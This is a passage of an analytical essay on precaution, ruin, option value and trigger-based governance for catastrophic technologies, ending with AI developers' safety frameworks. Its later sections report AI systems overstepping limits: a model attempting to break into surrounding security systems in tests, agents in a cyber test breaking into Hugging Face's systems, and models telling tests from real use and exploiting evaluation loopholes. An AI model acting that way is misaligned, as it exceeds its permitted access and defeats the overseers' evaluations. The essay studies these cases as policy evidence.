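The philosopher Catriona McKinnon defends maximin on moral grounds in the case of climate catastrophe. She compares two mistakes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people take precautions that turn out to be pointless, wasting money that could have done good elsewhere. In "Methane Nightmare", they take none, and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. If justice requires making the worst-off people, including those in future generations, as well off as possible, then avoiding the second mistake takes priority, however unlikely it is. She grants that this depends on a particular view of justice. Her other argument, which assumes less, is that people should not impose on their successors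 conditions they could not themselves accept.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance justifies precaution better than ignorance of the odds does. Risk-avoidance means giving worse outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known exactly. Better outcomes can still count, so a decision-maker could give the 100 million deaths extra weight and still refuse to pay $200 billion a year to cut the risk by a fifth.

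The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against the worst case where catastrophe is possible, for three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without good cause when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to apply the expected-loss rule properly, and someone who rejected maximin could accept both. Only the third calls for a different rule. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, adds a separate principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators who lack information pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

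Even where the odds are unknown, maximin can be the wrong rule. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns of serious problems with maximin when eliminating the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create new risks of unknown size. A ban on a medical technology might do all three.

### Ruin

The statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors would apply precaution in fewer cases but make it absolute in those cases. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish harm from ruin. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he then has nothing left to bet. For humanity, ruin would be extinction or some other total and irreversible loss.

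They give three reasons for treating ruin differently. First, small risks add up. If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, taking it once may look reasonable, but the same reasoning supports taking it again, and after 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is about 63% and still rising. Second, ruin is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Third, evidence comes too late. Regulators can withdraw a drug after seeing its side effects, but after an extinction no one would be left to correct the mistake.

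The rule applies only to harm that can spread through the whole system. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can often tell from how the system's parts are connected whether a harm could spread, without estimating its probability. They regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and well understood. For smaller or local harms, they allow precaution as one consideration among others.

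The absolute rule doesn't apply to the running example, because an event that killed 100 million people would leave nearly 99% of humanity alive. It would apply to a pathogen that might kill everyone, and in that case the size of the programme's budget would hardly matter.

The argument from repetition holds if the risk stays the same each time, but fails if the risk falls fast enough. If the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each repetition, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. Treating ruin as infinitely harmful is a bigger problem. If a ban on research slightly raised the chance of extinction by another route, its expected harm would be infinite too, and the decision-maker could no longer say that the option with the smaller chance of ruin was better. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating natural variation as practically safe, since life has survived billions of years of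 it. By that standard, farmers can safely plant the old crops instead of modified ones. The approach helps less with pathogens, because Taleb and colleagues list pandemics among the shocks that global connections make worse, and stopping one may require research.

Deciding which technologies threaten ruin is hard as well. Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should severely limit genetically modified crops. Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that their argument ignores basic biological constraints and relies on an unrealistic chain of events, in which a modified crop takes over the world's farms, a new disease destroys it and humanity starves. If the lab is right, people who use the test to avoid arguing about probability end up arguing about what is possible instead.

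### How much risk of extinction is acceptable

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, sets a limit on the risk of extinction directly. He derives it from three obligations to future people, which he calls fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. All three lead to an acceptable risk of 10^-20 (one in a hundred billion billion) or less.

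This limit would forbid a great deal. The physicists' estimate of three in a million before the first atomic test was 300 trillion times the limit. The corrected bound for the Brookhaven collider, under one in a trillion a year, is still 100 million times too high to show that the collider was acceptable. In practice, no safety report could show that. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, if a report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10^17, and nobody has evidence that precise. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

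Banning technologies wouldn't be enough to meet the standard either, because asteroids and volcanic eruptions surely pose a larger risk than 10^-20. Almost every option, including doing nothing, would fail. The standard can express how bad extinction would be, but a government with a limited budget couldn't use it to choose between measures.

Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, offer a more practical method. They describe the risk over 1,000 years with a lower and an upper probability, which avoids claiming to know a single figure. If the event in the standing example were extinction, the two would be about 0.1% and 63%. They match patterns of such probabilities to six levels of effort, from Level I, where society does nothing, to Level VI, where it goes on an extreme war footing and organises its economies around reducing the risk. The match also depends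 on which view of duty to future generations people hold: no regrets, fairness or maintaining options.

This approach takes deep uncertainty into account, but a range as wide as 0.1% to 63% could support very different levels of effort. The choice of moral view would then largely determine how much effort seems warranted. Baum objects to starting from the size of the risk. He thinks it more practical to begin with the measures that demand the least sacrifice, which would leave giving up whole technologies until late.

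### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy wanted people to make that sacrifice. By relinquishment he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His argument has six main premises:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will let small groups cause mass destruction, and self-replication will make the damage hard to contain.
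2. The danger is serious. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a noted optimist, who gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".
3. Escape is no answer. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them.
4. Defences will not arrive in time or will be as dangerous as the threat. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, and Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself.
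5. Nobody can take back knowledge once it is out, and the decisive breakthrough may come suddenly.
6. Relinquishment is feasible. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally because they were hard to create but would then be easy for others to copy, and treaties later banned biological and chemical weapons.

Joy concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice. The estimates in the second premise are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were much lower. The fourth premise matters more, because if some defences work, relinquishment is no longer the only choice. Joy supports that premise mainly with a hypothetical machine and the failure of missile defence, then extends the conclusion to genetics in a few sentences.

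He also needs the premise that people would lose little by giving up the technology. He says there is a limit to material needs and that some knowledge is best forgone, which comes close to Gardiner's second condition. But he accepts that genetic engineering may soon provide treatments for most diseases, and someone with one of those diseases would not consider the loss small. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) describes the choice as one between using a technology that might end civilisation and suffering through life without it.

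In the standing example, the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose that giving up the technology would remove the whole risk. Under the expected-loss rule, the decision-maker should give it up if its benefits are worth less than about $51 billion a year. Under maximin, the threshold is $1,000 billion a year.

That calculation assumes that everyone else gives it up too. The political scientist Daniel McIntosh (2010) argues in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* that they won't. States, firms and super-empowered individuals all fear falling behind a rival, so each has a reason to develop the technology even if all would be safer without it. Outsiders find it hard to tell defensive work from offensive, so even cautious research looks threatening. He thinks attempts at regulation are therefore virtually certain to fail. Joy himself called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk.

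McIntosh's reply is strongest for technologies that give their owner an advantage, such as human enhancement, his main subject. A state has much less reason to compete to develop a plague that would also kill its own population. Fear of rivals is therefore a weaker objection to giving up some narrow lines of pathogen research than to giving up genetics as a whole. McIntosh's reply also doesn't lessen the worry about a small group that wants to kill indiscriminately.

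The other standard reply is that dangerous knowledge can't be separated from useful knowledge. Joy concedes much of this. He says nuclear technology divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, but the new technologies do not. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside ordinary companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy. Joy hoped that new protection for trade secrets, a code of ethics for scientists and a willingness to blow the whistle would make this tolerable. But inspectors can only enforce limits that someone has already defined, and the mousepox researchers never set out to make a weapon.

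His own precedent is narrower than his proposal. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept studying microbiology, and scientists went on acquiring much of the knowledge that such weapons would need. The case supports bans on particular weapons, and perhaps on a few experiments with little other use, but it gives much less support to abandoning whole fields.

### Whether precaution forbids itself

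The best-known objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers the weakest versions sensible, because regulators should not need decisive evidence of harm before they act. He objects to versions that require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Regulation carries possible risks too, so the same principle forbids it. For instance, if the standing programme slows vaccine research, people may die of diseases that the vaccines would have prevented.

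The philosopher Neil Manson adds that if a catastrophe only has to be possible to trigger the principle, the precaution itself might cause one. A safety rule might provoke a war, or delay a discovery that would have saved humanity. The objection that any imagined harm can trigger the principle is therefore closely tied to the objection that the principle forbids its own precautions, because people can imagine harms from a precaution as well as from the technology it restricts.

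Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, once proposed ruling out any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. In the running example, this rules out both options, since 100 million people might die with or without the programme. He later claimed to prove that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice when used as a decision rule. The economist Alan Randall replies that the proof assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and judge at least which are more likely. Precaution is meant for cases where they can't. This limits where the proof applies, but people often know a little about likelihoods even when they can't supply numbers, and a good principle should still work when they have that knowledge.

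Most defenders respond by requiring some evidence. The philosopher David Resnik requires a threat to be plausible, which he judges partly by whether it fits with established science and whether anything similar has happened before. He insists that plausible doesn't mean probable. The distinction is useful for excluding magic and wild stories. In harder cases, I suspect people who call a threat implausible often mean it is too unlikely to bother with, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.

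The philosopher Daniel Steel has the most developed reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he begins with the weak principle that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Sunstein called such principles trivial because everyone already accepts them. Steel answers that they rule out any method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are unknown, and regulators have often treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait.

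Steel then asks decision-makers to specify the harm condition, the evidence condition and the response, subject to proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. To find the right version, decision-makers set a safety target and then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

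Suppose the target is to avoid any event that kills 100 million people. If any imaginable threat counts, the principle supports screening DNA orders because someone might engineer a deadly pathogen, and opposes it because screening might somehow start a war. The decision-maker can remove this inconsistency by counting only threats with a known mechanism. Biologists can describe how an engineered pathogen would spread, but nobody can describe how screening would start a war, so the principle now supports screening.

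This answers Manson's objection and most of Sunstein's. It works less well when the evidence on both sides is equally good. Suppose the same research could produce both a pathogen and the vaccine against a natural pandemic. A standard of evidence low enough to count the danger of the pathogen will also count the danger of going without the vaccine. Raising the standard to exclude the second danger may exclude the first as well. The decision-maker then has to compare the size and likelihood of the two dangers, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

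Proportionality doesn't fix a budget either. Efficiency means using the cheapest way to reach a safety target, but someone still has to choose the target and decide whether reaching it is worth the price. Steel's version could support a $10 billion screening programme and reject Joy's relinquishment if giving up a whole field would itself be catastrophic because of the cures it prevented. Between those extremes, it rules out missing probabilities as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't determine whether the programme would still be worth running at $50 billion.

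## Waiting to learn, with triggers for action set in advance

Under both the expected-loss rule and the precautionary rules, the decision-maker chooses now, using what she already knows. People who favour waiting point out that she will know more next year. They would pay for research first, hold the expensive programme in reserve, and set in advance the triggers that would oblige the government to start it.

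Research may show that the danger is small, which would free the money for something else. It may also show that the danger lies elsewhere. A government that had acted on Joy's 2000 essay might have spent two decades guarding against nanomachines that are still hypothetical, while paying too little attention to companies that make DNA to order. Some measures are also hard to undo. If a government closes a field of research, the laboratories disperse and the students train for something else, so a later government can't easily reopen it.

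She would learn almost nothing by waiting without research, because the event will probably not happen next year whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. In the standing example, a year without the event would lower her credence in the higher figure from 5% to 4.995%. It would take about twenty such years to fall below 4.9%, the point at which the programme no longer pays for itself. The case for delay therefore depends on research that can distinguish the two figures much sooner.

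### Option value

Economists studying the environment worked out what it is worth to keep a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either preserve or develop. If they preserve it this year, they can still develop it next year, but they can't restore it once they have developed it. If they may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth to them, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached much the same result in the same year.

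Waiting has option value only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the irreversible choice was to develop the land, so their result favoured caution. But precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as hard to reverse as the damage it prevents, particularly when the money goes into equipment with only one use. Option value is therefore a reason against publishing a pathogen's recipe, which nobody could withdraw, and also against building a $10 billion programme that would be useless if the danger proved small.

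### The standing example over ten years

Suppose the decision-maker is planning over a ten-year period, without discounting, and research will reveal the true chance after one year. As before, the programme yields a net $190 billion a year if the chance is one in a thousand and loses $9.8 billion a year if it is one in a million. The table gives the expected net benefit over the ten years.

| | Start now | Wait a year |
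|---|---|---|
| She can stop the programme at any time | $85.7 billion | $85.5 billion |
| She cannot stop it once it starts | $1.9 billion | $85.5 billion |
| She cannot stop it, and can start it only now | $1.9 billion | $0 |

If she waits, she will start the programme only if the news is bad, and there is a 5% chance of that. She would then gain $190 billion in each of nine years, or $1,710 billion in total, so the expected gain from waiting is 5% of that, or $85.5 billion. If she starts now and can stop, she gets the same $85.5 billion plus the first year's expected net benefit of $190 million. If she can't stop, she runs the programme for ten years whatever she learns, for an expected net benefit of $190 million a year, or $1.9 billion.

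The danger and the programme are the same in every row, but the results differ because the rows vary in which decision she can reverse. When she can reverse both starting and waiting, she loses only the first year's net benefit by waiting, so she can apply the expected-loss rule to that year alone. With 4% credence in the higher figure, the programme would lose $1.8 billion in the first year, so she should wait. When she can't reverse the programme, she should wait even though it passes the single-year test. When she can't start later, waiting means giving up the programme for good.

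If her credence in the higher figure were above about 34%, she should start the programme at once, even if she could never stop it, because losing a year of protection would outweigh the risk of paying for a useless programme.

Economists use "option value" for two slightly different amounts, and Traeger (2014) explains how they are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. For the programme she can't stop, her expected gain is $85.5 billion if she waits a year and learns the truth, but $1.7 billion if she waits and learns nothing. The difference, $83.8 billion, is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, which is what learning is worth to someone who hasn't committed herself. Studies of business investment more often compare waiting and learning with starting today, which gives $83.6 billion. This figure is lower because it subtracts the benefit she gives up in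 the first year.

Few measures fit one row exactly. A government can repeal a rule that makes companies screen DNA orders, but the companies can't recover what they spent on complying. Officials can sometimes divide a measure and leave the irreversible part until last. In 1976, for example, some experts proposed stockpiling swine-flu vaccine without yet vaccinating anyone.

### Does expected learning favour more prevention now?

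In the standing example, waiting a year doesn't make the danger any worse in later years, but other dangers accumulate. The harm from asbestos depends on how long people have breathed it, and climate change depends on the stock of carbon dioxide as well as this year's emissions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied dangers of this kind in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic product over two periods. Any damage comes in the second period and depends on the total consumed. Two societies face the same risk today, but one expects its scientists to learn more before the second period. The question is whether that society should consume less now than the other.

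Better science has two opposing effects on how much a society should sacrifice today. A society with better science can adjust later, consuming freely if the product is safe and cutting back if it isn't. It can therefore expect to be better off, which is a reason to sacrifice less now. But its future is also more variable, because bad news would require a sharp cut, and everything consumed earlier would make that cut harder. People who save more when their future income is uncertain would consume less today for the same reason. Gollier and colleagues call the first effect "learn then act" and the second "act then learn".

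Economists call that tendency to save prudence and measure it separately from risk aversion, the dislike of gambles. Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of better science justifies more prevention today only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage has only two possible levels, or if people's preferences belong to a family that economists often use. For other preferences, there is always a case in which better science calls for less prevention.

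The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose people are equally averse to gambling a given percentage of their consumption at every level of wealth, and let *g* measure that aversion. At consumption *x*, risk aversion is *g*/*x* and prudence is (*g* + 1)/*x*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if *g* is below 1. Published estimates of *g* run from 0.1 to 100, and economists need a value of about 30 to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. If *g* is above 1, expecting better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect product now.

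Irreversibility favours caution because people who can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays gain by keeping it small until they know more. In one simulation, with *g* at 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 units to 4 when people could undo the accumulation, and from 10 to under 2 when they couldn't. With *g* at 2, the two effects conflicted, and more information could raise or lower consumption. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) likewise holds that economic theory supports precaution only under certain conditions.

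So ongoing research doesn't by itself favour either delay or haste. The model fits super-empowering technologies best where the danger grows with use, for instance with each published laboratory method or each AI model that anyone can download. In those cases, it is also true that nobody can reduce the stock later.

### What to do early

The British scholar David Collingridge described a further difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers have come to depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. The third row of the table is an extreme version of this common problem, since the chance to act usually shrinks gradually.

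How much the cost of acting later can rise before waiting becomes a mistake depends on the alternative to waiting. In the second row, where the programme is irreversible, its yearly cost after a one-year delay could rise from $10 billion to about $195 billion before waiting did worse than starting now. That margin is so wide only because, on present knowledge, the programme's expected benefits barely exceed its cost. In the first row there is no margin, and any rise in cost strengthens the case for starting now. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended choices that are cheap to correct.

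Some work is worth doing early even if the main programme waits. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) begins with a reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends ten years on one may find that they chose the wrong threat or the wrong part of it, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specialised research done too soon has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

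Other kinds of work lose value if they wait. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned research that has to go through many stages in order, though he was least certain of this and noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of only a couple of years. He advised building general resources first and doing most of the specialised work when the danger is closer. He made an exception for early research into whether a risk is credible, which the case for delay depends on.

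Ord's advice depends on having time. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he estimated that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. For someone who expects the danger within five years, specialised work is no longer premature.

How much is research worth? In the first row of the table, learning the truth after a year raises the programme's value from $1.9 billion to $85.7 billion, so the decision-maker should be willing to pay up to $83.8 billion to find out. That sum relies on a price for each life. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids such a price because he doubts that it makes sense for global catastrophes, and uses cost-effectiveness instead:

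1. On present knowledge, find the measure that removes the most risk per dollar.
2. Suppose that research has settled what each measure costs and achieves, and choose again.
3. Work out what the new choice would cost at the old price per unit of risk removed, and subtract what it really costs.
4. Repeat this for many possible research results and take the average, which is the most that the research could be worth.

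Suppose the best measure known costs $10 billion and cuts the yearly risk by one in a million, and research reveals another that costs the same but cuts it by 1.5 in a million. That larger cut would have cost $15 billion at the old rate, so the research was worth up to $5 billion.

Barrett's illustration compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion over thirty years, with a year's emergency food for all of humanity, at $1.8 trillion. If the analysis includes nuclear war, the food has an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. If it leaves nuclear war out, asteroid tracking is almost certain to be better, and perfect information is worth $400 million. The inputs are rough, and these values are upper limits because real research never gives perfect information. They are also small compared with the price of the food, partly because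 Barrett's method only compares the cost-effectiveness of the two measures, while research in the standing example determines whether to adopt a measure at all.

### Triggers in practice

A government that promises to act later may find reasons not to when the time comes. Triggers are meant to prevent this. AI developers have adopted them more openly than most industries. Many have published capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

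These frameworks are a response to the evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two designs. Under the first, new evidence of risk triggers safeguards, while under the second, developers must supply evidence of safety before they release a model. The designs differ most when there is little evidence of either risk or safety, because the developer may then release the model under the first design but not under the second.

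Companies have moved some way towards requiring evidence of safety. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. OpenAI took a similar step in a more dangerous case. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

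OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold and that the new safeguards were good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a group of testers.

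A trigger is meant to prompt action before a danger is confirmed, and OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed this one. If it had waited, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker rules. This is a single case, though, and OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself.

A "cannot rule out" standard will also produce false alarms. In the standing example, a false alarm wastes $9.8 billion for every year it lasts. If no available test could rule out the danger, the trigger would fire on the first day, and the policy would be the same as acting now.

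### When the gauge stops measuring

A trigger needs a measure that still works near the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, where test answers appear in a model's training data. It built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

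Evaluators can see that kind of failure, because they know they need a harder test when a model scores 100%. A falsely low score is harder to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. It also warns that the risk may still be high when a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) finds nothing. OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it, while Astra never did. That is good news if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, but the result alone can't establish that it does.

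If the research in the standing example misses half of the cases in which the chance is one in a thousand, and the decision-maker does nothing unless it finds a danger, waiting is worth about $42.8 billion instead of $85.5 billion. That is still far more than the $1.9 billion from an irreversible start, so even unreliable research can justify waiting. But an all-clear should reassure her only a little, lowering her credence that the chance is one in a thousand from 5% to about 2.6%.

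### When the threshold moves

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer made the commitment in that form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix covers commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May.

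The change has a serious defence. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, the pause may only give the lead to less careful developers. People who want to learn before acting should also be willing to learn that a trigger was badly designed. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments.

But a pause would burden Anthropic itself, and the company could rewrite the rule that required one. When a company changes such a rule, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it has learned something or has decided that the promise is too burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established way to check developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. In the running example, a promise that the government keeps half the time is worth no more than a gauge that works half the time.

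Legislation would make a trigger harder to change. According to GovAI, company frameworks have already served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But legislators would also be slower to correct a bad threshold, and some of the first thresholds for a new technology will be bad.

### When the warning and the harm arrive together

Every trigger depends on people seeing the danger before it does its damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the abilities they require. It argues that people will still foresee those risks before they materialise if safety research speeds up in parallel.

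In July 2026 the warning and the harm came at the same time. AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, also played a key role. OpenAI had not yet declared any model Critical when the break-in happened. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company later concluded that the safeguards on its released products, which were not in place during the test, would have prevented the attack.

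OpenAI could respond by pausing some training and tightening its controls, because the damage was limited. With an engineered pathogen, the first clear sign might be people falling ill in several cities. A trigger for that danger has to rely on earlier signs, such as a published demonstration of a difficult step or a suspicious order for DNA. Earlier signs are weaker evidence, so they will cause more false alarms.

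Even a clear, early signal gives no protection until the response is working. If the programme in the standing example took three years to build after the trigger, the delay would cost $28.5 billion of the $85.5 billion that waiting is worth. The government could avoid some of that loss by drafting the law and training the inspectors during the research. Those steps cost much less than running the programme, and trained inspectors would still be useful if the danger came from a different technology.

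## Letting the technology develop and correcting harm as it appears

A government that sets triggers still expects to restrain the technology if the evidence turns out bad. Supporters of the fourth answer would let people build and use it, watch for harm, and fix what goes wrong. They accept that some people will get hurt, but they think early restraint hurts more people, most of whom nobody counts.

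### Trial and error against anticipation

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, gives the most developed version of this view. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority regulates trials to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things separately and society learns to recover from mistakes.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, sets out the principles behind the argument. Nobody can be certain what a new thing will do. The same objects and acts produce both safety and harm, so banning a drug that injures a few patients also denies it to those it would have cured. And a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because people who never meet small dangers don't learn to cope with large ones. Wildavsky called the usual policy "trial without error" and thought it self-defeating,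 since people can't discover a benefit without risking a mistake.

By Short's account, Wildavsky did prefer anticipation where officials can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, prevention may do more harm than good. In the running example, the decision-maker knows the programme would cut the risk by a fifth, but her two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand. Wildavsky would probably have told her to rely mainly on resilience.

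He also thought richer societies are safer. In an article on risk for Econlib, an economics website, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky point out that American deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 22 in 2003. They cite an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income lowers the risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, an expensive safety rule can cause deaths by lowering people's incomes.

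Short agrees that life has become safer, but he gives governments part of the credit. Public-health officials found many hazards by monitoring for them, which is a form of anticipation. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up gains and losses across a whole society, which offers little comfort to people who suffer from other people's errors.

### Who has to prove what

In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More turned the same outlook into a rule for policy. He based it largely on a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted emerging technologies. The first of the rule's nine components places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict an innovation. The rule also requires officials to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms and to keep their measures proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

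So far this is close to the expected-loss rule with every cost included. But Bet On It's *The Proactionary Principle*, a blog post that praises the idea, quotes a component called triage, which puts known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. According to a blog post at Econlib (2007), More also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. An engineered pandemic is hypothetical, but its deaths would be irreversible, so the two priorities conflict in the case that matters most here.

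In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016) argues that innovation should be allowed by default and that regulators should have to justify exceptions with a strict comparison of benefits and costs. One of his examples is the genetic-testing company 23andMe. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit, and later let it offer only limited results.

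Thierer says precaution might make sense for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The danger in the standing example is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but it is neither highly probable nor clearly immediate. If a harm must meet all five conditions, the programme fails the test. But Thierer also accepts that governments restrict the possession of uranium, even though any given owner is unlikely to build a bomb. This suggests that a large enough harm can justify precaution even at a low probability.

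He also thinks people are too ready to believe predictions of disaster. Vivid events stay in the memory, alarming stories sell, and campaign groups raise money from fear. This helps explain why false warnings spread, but it doesn't show which warnings are false. Most panics over new technology pass, and supporters of this approach can point to forecasts of mass bioterror that didn't come true by their predicted dates. But a good record is weak evidence about rare events. In the standing example, even a century without the event would lower the decision-maker's credence in the higher figure only from 5% to about 4.5%.

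### Forgone benefits in the standing example

Suppose the programme also delays medical treatments and other benefits worth $50 billion a year. Its full cost rises from $10 billion to $60 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 3,300 a year. The decision-maker's average estimate is still 1 in 19,600, far too low to justify the programme. It saves an expected 1,019 lives a year, while the delayed benefits are worth 5,000 lives at her valuation. To justify the programme, she would have to give the higher figure about a 30% chance of being right.

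A much smaller delay would also have changed the answer. The programme originally passed by only $190 million a year, so 20 deaths a year from delayed treatments would make it fail. Someone who uses minimax regret would still run it, because doing nothing forgoes $140 billion a year if the higher figure is right, while running the programme wastes about $60 billion a year if the lower one is right.

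The $50 billion figure is invented, and real estimates of forgone benefits are hard to find. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. But nobody can observe the machines engineers would have built without the regulation. People who distrust forecasts of disaster should be equally wary of forecasts of cures. The loss also depends on the preventive measure. Screening DNA orders might delay very little, while giving up genetic engineering would delay a great deal.

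### What closing nuclear plants cost

Economists can measure the harm from precaution better when a government stops using a technology that already works. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions with different price rises to estimate how much less electricity people used and how many more died in cold weather. In 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The evacuation after the accident killed an estimated 1,232 people.

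Closing the plants could not undo the accident, so that comparison doesn't show whether Japan should have closed them. The deaths from higher prices should instead be compared with the expected deaths from keeping the reactors running.

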